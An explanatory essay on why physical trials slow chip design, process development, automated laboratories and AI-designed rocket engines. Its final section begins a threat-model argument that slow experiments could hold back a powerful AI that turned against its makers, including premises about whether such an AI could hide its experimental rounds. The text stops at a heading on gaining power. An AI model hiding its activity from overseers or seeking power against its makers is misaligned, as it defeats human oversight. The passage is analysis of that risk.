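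## New chip designs and manufacturing processes

A new computer chip is the result of two separate projects. Designers decide how to connect billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the chip's calculations. Process engineers work out how to make those transistors, and the wires between them, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Designers can do most of their testing in software, but process engineers, like drug developers, have to wait months for physical results while a wafer goes through the factory. Many designs can share one process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as "2 nanometre", which no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.

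### Testing a design before manufacture

Designers describe a circuit in a language that resembles computer code, then simulate it to check that it behaves as they intended. Detailed simulation of a large chip often runs at a few thousand clock cycles a second or fewer, while the real chip will run at billions. Companies therefore also copy the design onto banks of reprogrammable chips, which are much faster. *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the two companies ran tens of trillions of cycles this way within days. But a finished chip running at two billion cycles a second would get through 20 trillion in under three hours, so customers will soon put it into situations that no test reached.

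Chip designers cannot test every case, because a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, because a table inside the chip lacked five entries. Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. Chip companies have since used formal verification more, in which software proves that a circuit gives the right answer for every input. It works best on small, well-defined parts, such as dividers.

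Once the design is finished, the factory orders a mask set, the patterned plates it uses to print the chip's layers. For an advanced process, a set costs more than ten million dollars by common estimates, and the first chips arrive several months later. If they contain a serious mistake, the company has to pay for new masks and wait again. Designers therefore scatter unused transistors across the chip, so that they can often repair a mistake by changing only the wiring, which takes fewer masks.

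### Why fewer chips work first time

First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip needs no correction before production. Siemens, which sells software for designing and checking chips, has tracked the rate since 2007 in surveys run with Wilson Research Group. The rate stayed between 30 and 33% for years, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and then fell sharply:

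| Survey | First-silicon success | How Siemens says it found participants |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | About 30–33% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | A company that supplies screened participants |
| 2026 | 5% | Same as in 2024 |

The 2022 figure comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, and the latest figure comes from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

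A change in survey method may explain part of the fall. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons between 2022 and 2024, because the new recruitment method reached a different group of people. But Siemens' accounts of the change disagree, since Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from industry lists, much as in earlier years.

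The fall from 14% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop in samples of this size. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 320 of the 604 participants worked on this kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. However, designers of processors and AI chips were especially well represented in 2026, and their chips are among the hardest to get right. Siemens also has a commercial reason to emphasise how difficult checking has become.

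Greater complexity is still a plausible cause. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the worst failures now tend to arise where separately checked parts meet. A circuit can pass all its tests, and its software can run properly on a simulated chip, but the two may fail together under a real workload. Inexperience may contribute too. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds that the decline is especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and others that used to buy chips and now design their own.

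A fairly small increase in missed errors could produce the whole decline. If designers miss an average of *b* serious errors per chip, and the errors occur at random, the chance of missing none is e^(−*b*). A success rate of 30% then corresponds to an average of 1.2 missed errors, and a rate of 5% to an average of 3.0. Under this assumption, two and a half times as many missed errors would cut the success rate to a sixth, though real errors are spread less evenly between projects.

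Schedule pressure is harder to separate from complexity, because complex chips make projects late, which leaves less time for checking. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the share of late projects rose from about two thirds to 75%. Some companies may also choose to manufacture early and treat the first chips as a test, as SpaceX did with its rockets, because real chips run much faster than any simulation. Foster doesn't claim that the survey establishes any single cause.

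Better design software hasn't prevented the decline in the success rate, and neither has AI so far. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond pilot projects to check designs, but only 9.0% use it broadly throughout the work. The success rate might have fallen further without AI.

The success rate also doesn't show how many versions a chip needs. By the 1/*p* rule, a 5% chance would mean 20 versions on average, but companies need far fewer because the first chips show them what to correct. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* reports that success with the second version improved from 2012 to 2018, while success with the first got worse. Over a longer period, better design methods have helped make far larger chips possible. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors,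 and the largest AI processors now have over 200 billion. Companies still get such chips working after a few versions, which would be impossible if they had to find most of the errors in manufactured chips.

### A wafer's months in the factory

The factory builds a chip layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines coat the wafer with a thin film, cover it with a light-sensitive material and shine a pattern onto it. They wash away part of the light-sensitive material and etch the film where it is uncovered. Other machines add atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface, clean it and measure the result. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, report that the whole process has hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which use plasma, an electrically charged gas. Processing an advanced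 wafer usually takes about three months, sometimes longer.

Process engineers call one round a learning cycle. They run wafers through the factory, find out what went wrong and change the recipe. If every question needed a complete pass, they would get about four answers a year, so they have several ways to avoid waiting:

- They run wafers through only a few steps, such as those for one layer of wiring, and measure the result within days or weeks.
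- They make test chips, which consist largely of memory. Memory is a regular grid, so the position of a failed cell shows where to cut the chip open and look for the fault.
- They start new wafers before the old ones are finished, and adjust the later steps when results come in.
- They split batches. Wafers usually travel in boxes of 25. To test three changes, engineers can give three wafers each of the eight possible combinations and leave one over for comparison.

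The split batch answers three questions in one round, and also shows whether the changes affect one another.

### Defects and chip yield

A new process usually makes some working chips long before it makes enough of them to sell at a profit. Chip yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a tiny break in a wire can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects land at random, the chance that a chip has none is

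chip yield = e^(−defects per area × chip area)

This is the same formula as for missed design errors. AleksandarK, in *Intel 18A Yields Are Actually Okay, And The Math Checks Out*, gives 0.4 defects per square centimetre for Intel's 18A process in August 2024. A chip of one square centimetre would then have a yield of e^(−0.4 × 1), or 67%. Larger chips would do much worse until engineers removed most of the defects:

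| Chip area | Yield at 0.4 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 67% | 90% |
| 4 cm² | 20% | 67% |
| 8 cm² | 4% | 45% |

The formula somewhat underestimates the share of large chips without defects, because real defects tend to cluster. Companies also design chips to tolerate some defects. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of about eight square centimetres, has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells most H100s with 132 or fewer switched on. The spare blocks provide a margin, like the extra tubes at Hanford, so a chip with a few faulty blocks is still usable.

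Good engineers reduce the number of learning cycles by removing more defects in each one. Suppose a new process starts with 2 defects per square centimetre and needs to get down to 0.1. A team that removes a fifth of the remaining defects in each cycle needs 14 cycles, while a better team that removes two fifths needs six. At three months per cycle, that shortens the work from three and a half years to one and a half, though in practice the cycles overlap.

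### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Some steps of the process took decades to develop. Lithography, the printing of patterns with light, is limited by the light's wavelength. The narrowest lines that one exposure can print, with gaps of equal width, are about

line width = 0.25 × *λ* / NA

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. For many years, the best machines used ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with the lower NA of 0.33 in the first production machines, the limit is about 10 nanometres.

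In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first images made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and many in the audience didn't believe them. Samsung began using EUV in production only in 2018, and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC in 2019.

Physicists understood the main difficulty early on. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the whole machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even very good mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, only about 2% is left (0.7^11), so the machine needs a very powerful source.

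ASML, the Dutch company that builds EUV lithography machines, produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. Around 2010 the source delivered only a few watts, but a factory needed about 250 to print more than a hundred wafers an hour. ASML reached that level in 2017. Its engineers also had to keep tin off the mirrors, while other companies worked on defect-free masks and better light-sensitive materials.

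EUV took three decades partly because older machines kept improving, which made it less urgent. In 2012 ASML's three largest customers agreed to put money into speeding up its development. But the original theory couldn't predict how long a mirror would last next to exploding tin, or which arrangement of pulses would give enough light, so engineers had to build the light sources and run them to find out.

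### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel planned to sell its first 10-nanometre chips in about 2016, before EUV would be ready. It wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as its previous process did, although doubling was more usual. The chips' finest wires were to be 18 nanometres wide, half what one exposure could print, so Intel used complicated extra steps to turn each printed line into four. It also replaced copper with cobalt in some of the wiring and placed electrical contacts directly on top of the transistors' gates.

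Yields were very poor. In 2018 Intel shipped small quantities of one laptop processor with its graphics section switched off, and mass production began only in 2019. Bob Swan, Intel's chief executive, said that year that the company had aimed for too large a jump.

TSMC achieved roughly the same increase in transistor density in two steps, with a 10-nanometre process in 2017 and a 7-nanometre one in 2018. The 7-nanometre process packed transistors about as densely as Intel's 10-nanometre process. Its finest wires were about 20 nanometres wide, just wide enough to make with a simpler doubling method. In 2019 TSMC used EUV for a few layers of an improved 7-nanometre process, so its engineers learned to use the new machines on a process they already knew. It then used EUV for many more layers in its 5-nanometre process in 2020.

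Intel's approach resembles the all-up testing that saved NASA several flights, but it delayed Intel by years. The arithmetic for the Saturn V was based on the assumption that engineers could identify the part that had failed and fix it without upsetting the rest. This is mostly true of rocket stages, which fire one after another and send back measurements. In a chip process, hundreds of steps affect the same few nanometres of material, and it can be hard to tell which of them ruined a chip. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of changes. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* changes, so two changes form one pair and eight form 28.

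The size of the jump may not fully explain the 10-nanometre problems. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* blames them mainly on Intel's culture. TSMC also had large customers, such as Apple, that wanted a new process every year, which made delays expensive and gave its engineers plenty of wafers to learn from. But Intel's management has since drawn a similar lesson about step size from a second process.

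### Intel 18A and TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Intel's 18A process also introduced two large changes together, CTech reports. One was a new kind of transistor, with the gate that switches the current surrounding the silicon on all sides. The other was supplying power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. This time Intel had partly separated the risks. In 2023 it tested the back-side power supply on a chip with older transistors. It later cancelled 20A, which was meant to bring both changes to market, and concentrated on 18A, according to HotHardware's *Intel Downplays Reports Of 18A Chip Yield Woes Following Broadcom Chip Test*.

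TSMC adopted a similar transistor in its 2-nanometre process but left back-side power for a later process. Both companies were in production by the end of 2025, so Intel's larger step put it ahead of TSMC on back-side power, but its early yields were poor. In June 2026 David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, admitted that the step had been too large and had caused part of the delay (TechNews, *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利*, 2026). Intel now stabilises a process's performance before working on its yield month by month.

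The published yields for 18A are hard to compare. PC Gamer's *Intel's bad news year rolls on as new 18A chip manufacturing node* repeated a report of about 10% in 2025 but doubted that anyone outside Intel could check it. That October, Zinsner called the yields "adequate to address the supply", according to The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025). In November 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, now Intel's chief executive, put the yield at 70%, but Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that Tan didn't say how Intel measured it.

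Under the yield formula, a yield of 10% for a chip of one square centimetre means 2.3 defects per square centimetre, nearly six times the figure from August 2024. A yield of 70% means 0.36, only slightly better than the 2024 figure. The 10% was probably wrong, or it also excluded chips that worked but were too slow or used too much power, because Intel's defect density is unlikely to have risen nearly sixfold and then fallen back. Nobody outside Intel can work out how much its engineers gained from each learning cycle without knowing what each yield figure measures.

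There is better evidence that 18A has become usable. Intel produced more than it had expected in the second quarter of 2026, thanks to higher yields and shorter cycle times (Intel, 2026). An outside customer has signed up for 18A-P, an improved version with the same design rules. In June, 18A-P entered risk production (early manufacture before the process is fully proven).

By July 2026, customers had sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for its 2-nanometre process as they had for its 3-nanometre process at the same stage, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*. TSMC aims to process 120,000 wafers a month with the 2-nanometre process by the end of the year, a fifth more than it had planned, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026). Both numbers partly reflect demand for AI chips,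 so they don't prove that the process was easier to develop.

Both companies say their next processes are improving faster than their last ones. TSMC's A14 is ahead of where its 2-nanometre process was at the same stage (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*). Intel's 14A has fewer defects than planned, and Zinsner says Intel hasn't reduced defects this quickly since its 22-nanometre process, more than a decade ago. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that inspection has changed since then, so Intel may not be counting the same things as defects. Intel plans risk production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028. Because 14A uses improved versions of 18A's transistor and power supply, its engineers have fewer completely new problems to solve. If 14A arrives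 on time, that would support the case for smaller steps, though Intel's experience with 18A would also have helped.

### Engineers against algorithms

Etching shows why process development still needs so many trials. A plasma etching machine has settings for pressure, electrical power, temperature and the flow of several gases, which can be combined in trillions of ways. Nobody can calculate exactly what each combination will do to a wafer. Each experiment costs over a thousand dollars, so engineers typically try about a hundred combinations. Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, studied whether algorithms could find a good combination more cheaply.

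The contest was a game played on a simulator, because real wafers would have been expensive and would have varied too much for a fair comparison. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. They chose a recipe of 11 settings, and the simulator, which was based on physics and real data, returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. To win, a player had to bring all the measurements within tolerance at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000, regardless of size. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

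Six process engineers took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. Three people without relevant experience also played, for comparison. The engineers typically tried four recipes at a time, and in 95% of their recipes they changed only one or two settings. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. At four recipes per round, that would buy 84 recipes in 21 rounds.

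The three algorithms all used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts how far any untried recipe will be from the target and how uncertain that prediction is. One of the algorithms used a rule of this form, choosing the recipe *x* with the lowest value of

*μ*(*x*) − *κσ*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the predicted distance from the target, *σ* is the uncertainty in that prediction and *κ* sets how much the algorithm favours recipes with more uncertain predictions. A recipe can therefore be worth trying because it is predicted to come close to the target or because nobody has tried anything similar.

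The algorithms began with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching, then tried one recipe at a time. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and normally stopped a run when its cost matched the best engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target before then, 11 of them with the best algorithm. They let one other run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000, about seven times the engineer's.

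The results changed when the best engineer started the work and an algorithm finished it. The engineer's data and a narrower range for the settings were passed to the algorithm at one of five points:

| Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | 105,000 dollars |
| Algorithms alone | Cheaper than the engineer in 13 of 300 runs |
| Engineer, then algorithm from the earliest point | Cheaper in 20 to 43% of runs, depending on the algorithm |
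| Engineer, then best algorithm from the middle point | Median of 52,000 dollars |

Handing over later than the middle point raised the cost again. The engineer's advantage was knowing which range of settings to search. A random recipe was about 90 times as likely to succeed within that narrower range as in the whole range. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing within the narrower range would have beaten the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did when it searched the whole range. Near the target, the settings interacted strongly, and changing one or two at a time no longer worked well. The algorithms could change all of them together, so the money spent on extra recipes from the engineer at that stage was mostly wasted.

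The experiment covered one simulated step out of the hundreds in a real process, and a simulator can't include effects that its builders don't know about. The experiment also measured cost rather than time. The algorithms tried recipes one at a time, so 30,000 dollars would pay for 15 rounds, while an engineer testing four at a time would have spent it in six, so the cheaper method could be slower in a factory where each round takes days.

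### Newer AI methods

Since 2023, software has continued to replace physical trials mainly where engineers already understand the physics. For example, they have long calculated how light will blur a pattern so that they can distort the mask to compensate. In 2024 TSMC began using Nvidia's cuLitho software, which makes these calculations much faster. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a survey from February 2026, lists many AI systems for modelling transistors and processes, including neural networks that speed up simulations of advanced devices. Such systems help engineers choose better experiments, but chipmakers publish too little to show whether they now need fewer learning cycles for a new process node.

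AI can also find rules that people can use. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, published in August 2026, researchers used Bayesian optimisation to choose four settings for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. They then used the results to work out a strategy that a person could follow. An experimenter searched the same range without an algorithm, adjusting one setting after another, and nearly matched the best film after 58 runs. The algorithm explored first and the person second, the reverse of the order that worked best for Kanarik and colleagues. An algorithm has far less to search with four settings than with the eleven in their study.

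Kanarik and colleagues suggested building an expert's knowledge into the algorithms, so that the engineer could hand the work over to them sooner. AI systems trained on published etching research might supply some of that knowledge. But the researchers expected that even an algorithm with this knowledge would need new measurements close to the target, where small changes in several settings combine in ways that can't be seen in earlier data.

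## AI systems that choose the experiments

The etching contest took place on a simulator, but some laboratories now use similar algorithms to choose real experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and instruments return the result to the algorithm. The robots shorten each cycle, and the algorithm should reduce the number of experiments. Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, the method from the contest.

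### Bayesian optimisation step by step

In an invented example, chemists want to find the temperature at which a reaction turns the most raw material into product. Before they start, they expect the reaction to convert about 40% of the material at any temperature, give or take 20 percentage points. They run it at 70 °C, and it converts 60%.

The algorithm first fits a model to the results so far. This is commonly a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose the correlation *ρ* is 0.6 between results ten degrees apart and 0.13 between results twenty degrees apart. The reaction did 20 points better than expected at 70 degrees, so the model raises its prediction for any other temperature by *ρ* × 20 points. For 80 degrees, the prediction rises from 40% to 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 52%.

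The model then estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One result reduces the uncertainty from 20 points to 20 × √(1 − *ρ*²), which is 16 points at 80 degrees but almost 20 at 90, because a result at 70 degrees does little to improve a prediction that far away.

Next, the algorithm chooses an experiment. One popular rule picks the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new result would beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. If *μ* is the prediction, *σ* its uncertainty and *b* the best result so far, then

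expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*) × Φ(*z*) + *σ* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. For three of the possible temperatures, the rule gives:

| Temperature | Predicted conversion | Uncertainty (points) | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 58% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 80 °C | 52% | 16 | 3.2 |
| 90 °C | 43% | 20 | 2.1 |

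The chemists should try 80 degrees, although the model predicts a better result at 75. They add the new result to the data, and the algorithm refits the model. They repeat this process until they run out of money or no setting seems likely to improve the result much.

The algorithm can choose experiments without any chemical knowledge, but it needs an assumption about how quickly results change from one setting to the next. If the reaction works well only within a degree of 93 °C, an algorithm that assumes gradual changes may never test that range. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated searches for peaks of different widths and found that steeper peaks took proportionally more experiments to find.

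### How many experiments the algorithms save

Researchers measure the saving with an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the algorithm needs

Both methods have to reach the same result. Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 such factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. They summarise this as a sixfold advantage over random sampling, but only 19 of the factors compare an algorithm with random sampling, and the median of those is 5. The other 14 use a different baseline, such as a grid of evenly spaced settings, a person or another algorithm.

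Only seven of the factors come from physical experiments with both methods. In the rest, researchers replayed tables of old results or used computer models. The seven physical comparisons have a higher median, 18, so the advantage seems to persist in a real laboratory. But some of these factors depend heavily on how they are calculated. In one project, researchers tested the toughness of 600 structures on a grid, three times each, and an algorithm found a better structure with 18 times fewer experiments. The same project also appears with a factor of 56, because the researchers recalculated it for a different target performance.

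Another factor, 37.5, comes from a search for quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The researchers first made 150 samples spread evenly across nine settings. The algorithm then beat the best of them within four more experiments. The factor is 150 divided by 4, but the algorithm had learned from those 150 samples, so the whole search took 154 experiments.

Random search is also a weak baseline. If one recipe in a hundred is good enough, random search needs a hundred attempts on average by the 1/*p* rule, but a chemist who knows the field wouldn't choose at random. Suppose random search needs 120 experiments, a chemist 26 and an algorithm 20. The algorithm's acceleration factor is then 6 against random search but 1.3 against the chemist. Only two of the 33 published factors involve a person, and both are 1.3. One compares the person with random search, so it doesn't measure Bayesian optimisation.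 The other comes from a simulated synthesis in which people needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and the algorithm needed ten.

People are good at problems with one setting, but the algorithms' advantage tends to grow as settings are added. In a harder contest, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to get the most product from a reaction, using a large table of real results. The chemists did 15% better over the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook their average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions in the table within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. Kanarik's etching engineers also started well and struggled later.

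Using existing knowledge can save as many experiments as using an algorithm to choose them. When researchers gave an algorithm the results of a mechanical simulation before it began a search for tough structures, it needed a tenth as many physical experiments as the same kind of algorithm without those results. This supports the idea that designers could skip many trials by making better use of known physics.

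As in the etching contest, though, fewer experiments don't always mean fewer rounds. A laboratory with enough equipment could test all 1,800 samples from the grid of structures in one round, while an algorithm that needs only 100 experiments but runs them one at a time takes 100 rounds.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein production

In February 2026 OpenAI announced an experiment in which its language model GPT-5 replaced both the chemist and the optimisation algorithm. The company worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that progress in much of life science is limited by how many times researchers can repeat the build-test loop.

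Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break bacteria open, add DNA with the instructions for a protein, and mix in salts, sugars and other ingredients that keep the cells' machinery working. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that produced a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram. It designed plates with 384 tiny wells each, and most plates tested 78 mixtures four times each. Robots filled the wells and measured how brightly they glowed, usually after 20 hours.

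Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from general knowledge, without any results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, many of them suggested by GPT-5 |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a rival team's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
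| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way to select GPT-5's designs |

These add up to about 28,000 mixtures, though Smith and colleagues give totals of 29,527 for the six rounds and 36,000 for the whole project. The lowest cost fell in every round. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, which the rival team had published.

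The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. On the published figures, a litre became about 23% cheaper and produced 27% more protein. Cell extract and DNA had accounted for over 90% of the old cost, so most of the saving per litre must have come from using less of them. But the standard procedure put the same amounts of extract and DNA into every well, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen those amounts. Its main contribution was finding other ingredients that gave more protein from less extract.

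Nobody tested a similar number of mixtures chosen by chemists or by Bayesian optimisation, so the project gives no acceleration factor. Performance jumped in round 4, when several things changed at once. There is some evidence that GPT-5's own reasoning helped, since it had suggested several of the ingredients behind the rival team's success before it saw that team's paper. A second language model graded the designs in the early rounds, but at least for this problem, its grades were not a reliable guide to which experiments were worth running, because some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades.

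Results in the small wells were also an imperfect guide to results in the tubes used for the final comparison, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the wells. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in wells, while another produced 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in wells. The researchers may therefore have rejected mixtures that would have done better in tubes.

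The six rounds took six months, with the last three taking only two months in total. Mistakes by GPT-5 wasted little of that time, since only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one, a unit conversion error left every test well with nothing but two sugars. Automation fit a huge number of component tests into a few rounds, which saved human work, but it is much less clear that it reduced the number of physical trials.

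### The A-Lab dispute

A self-driving laboratory can also miscount its successes. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Software picks compounds that calculations predict to be stable and proposes recipes based on published ones. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, then other software examines the product with X-rays and revises the recipe if the attempt failed.

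In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, at 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World. That is about nine experiments per compound. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the quality of the analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the products with Palgrave, and their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The paper argued that software couldn't yet reliably interpret X-ray patterns like the A-Lab's, and that the predictions often ignored disorder, where different atoms share the same positions in a crystal.

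Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team later checked the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called the other four inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. The correction raises the count only to about ten experiments per compound. But remaking known compounds at that rate is much less impressive than discovering new ones, because other chemists may already have done the hard part.

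*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging such laboratories by a single acceleration factor. It calls for separate counts of the experiments attempted, the experiments that give valid measurements, and the findings that independent tests confirm. Separate counts would have made the A-Lab dispute easier to settle, since the disagreement was about the third count.

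*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that predictions of new materials now outnumber the materials chemists make by orders of magnitude, and that automated synthesis hasn't considerably changed the overall rate at which chemists make them. According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), high temperatures and processes with many steps are still hard to automate.

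### Rocket engines generated by software

In antibody discovery, better design with AI can sometimes replace most of the screening. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, is trying to do the same for rocket engines. Its software, Noyron, turns a list of requirements, such as thrust and fuel, into a complete engine design for a metal 3D printer.

In June 2024 LEAP 71 fired a copper engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, the same propellants as the F-1. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* reports that the engine worked on the first try and completed all its tests. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), from AEL, the British company that owns the test stand, confirms a long burn at a thrust of 5 kilonewtons. This was a first-attempt success for the engine, but would count as a component test for a whole rocket.

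Noyron could draw on a lot of existing engineering. The company calls it a computational engineering model, and 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* says the software has physics and engineering knowledge built in. Engineers also have decades of experience with small kerosene engines. The F-1 had over a thousand times the thrust. Rocketdyne needed about 2,000 tests to cure its combustion instability, which is generally a greater danger in large chambers. A small engine that works the first time therefore doesn't show that the software could have saved those tests.

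LEAP 71 now says that Noyron's kerosene engines are "first-time-right", but Davies reports in TCT Magazine that the company made this claim after a year of firing engines from 1.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons in different materials and layouts. Engineers can use each firing to improve the software, so later engines may need fewer attempts. This saves trials overall if the company sells many similar engines, but developing the software still requires trials.

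Methane is a harder test, and LEAP 71 says it is only close to getting methane engines right on the first attempt. It has fired two 20-kilonewton methane engines, one with an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle and one with an aerospike, in which the hot gas flows along the outside of a central spike. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* reports that designing, building and testing them took less than three weeks. Most of the public information about these engines comes from the company's own announcements, which don't give a full count of firings and failures, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

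A larger engine would be better evidence. Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a manufacturer had printed a 200-kilonewton methane aerospike designed with Noyron, with firings planned for later in the year. Its thrust would be ten times that of the earlier methane engines, so the designers have much less experience to rely on.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Most scientists use AI to think of experiments and analyse results, while people still do the laboratory work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later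 stage of research in the past two years.

This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts when design gets faster and testing doesn't. But the scientists were describing their own work, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. A backlog can also grow while research speeds up. If a laboratory goes from 10 new ideas a month to 30, and from 10 tests a month to 15, it learns faster, but its backlog grows by 15 ideas a month.

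In most fields, robots can't yet clear the queue of experiments. James Zou, who develops AI research tools at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly do certain chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be too expensive. Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in laboratory sciences, checking a prediction means doing the experiment.

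A long backlog would matter less if AI could pick out the best ideas in it. If narrowing the list raised the share of correct ideas from one in 20 to one in five, the 1/*p* rule implies that the average number of tests per correct idea would fall from 20 to five. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could probably help with this choice, but the survey didn't examine how good the untested hypotheses were. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Safer projects need fewer attempts per success, but the successes may be less important.

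## The argument about powerful AI

Slow experiments hold back many scientists who use AI, and they might also hold back an AI far more capable than any scientist. Some people find this reassuring. If such an AI turned against its makers, it would have to wait for test results too, and someone might notice what it was doing. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI's aims require new physical technology.
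2. Developing that technology takes many successive rounds.
3. Greater intelligence cannot remove most of those rounds.
4. Each round has a minimum duration.
5. The AI cannot hide the rounds, run them in parallel or delegate them.

If all five premises are true, the AI needs years, and people have a good chance of stopping it. If a premise is only partly true, the delay may be shorter but still exist.

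### Gaining power with existing technology

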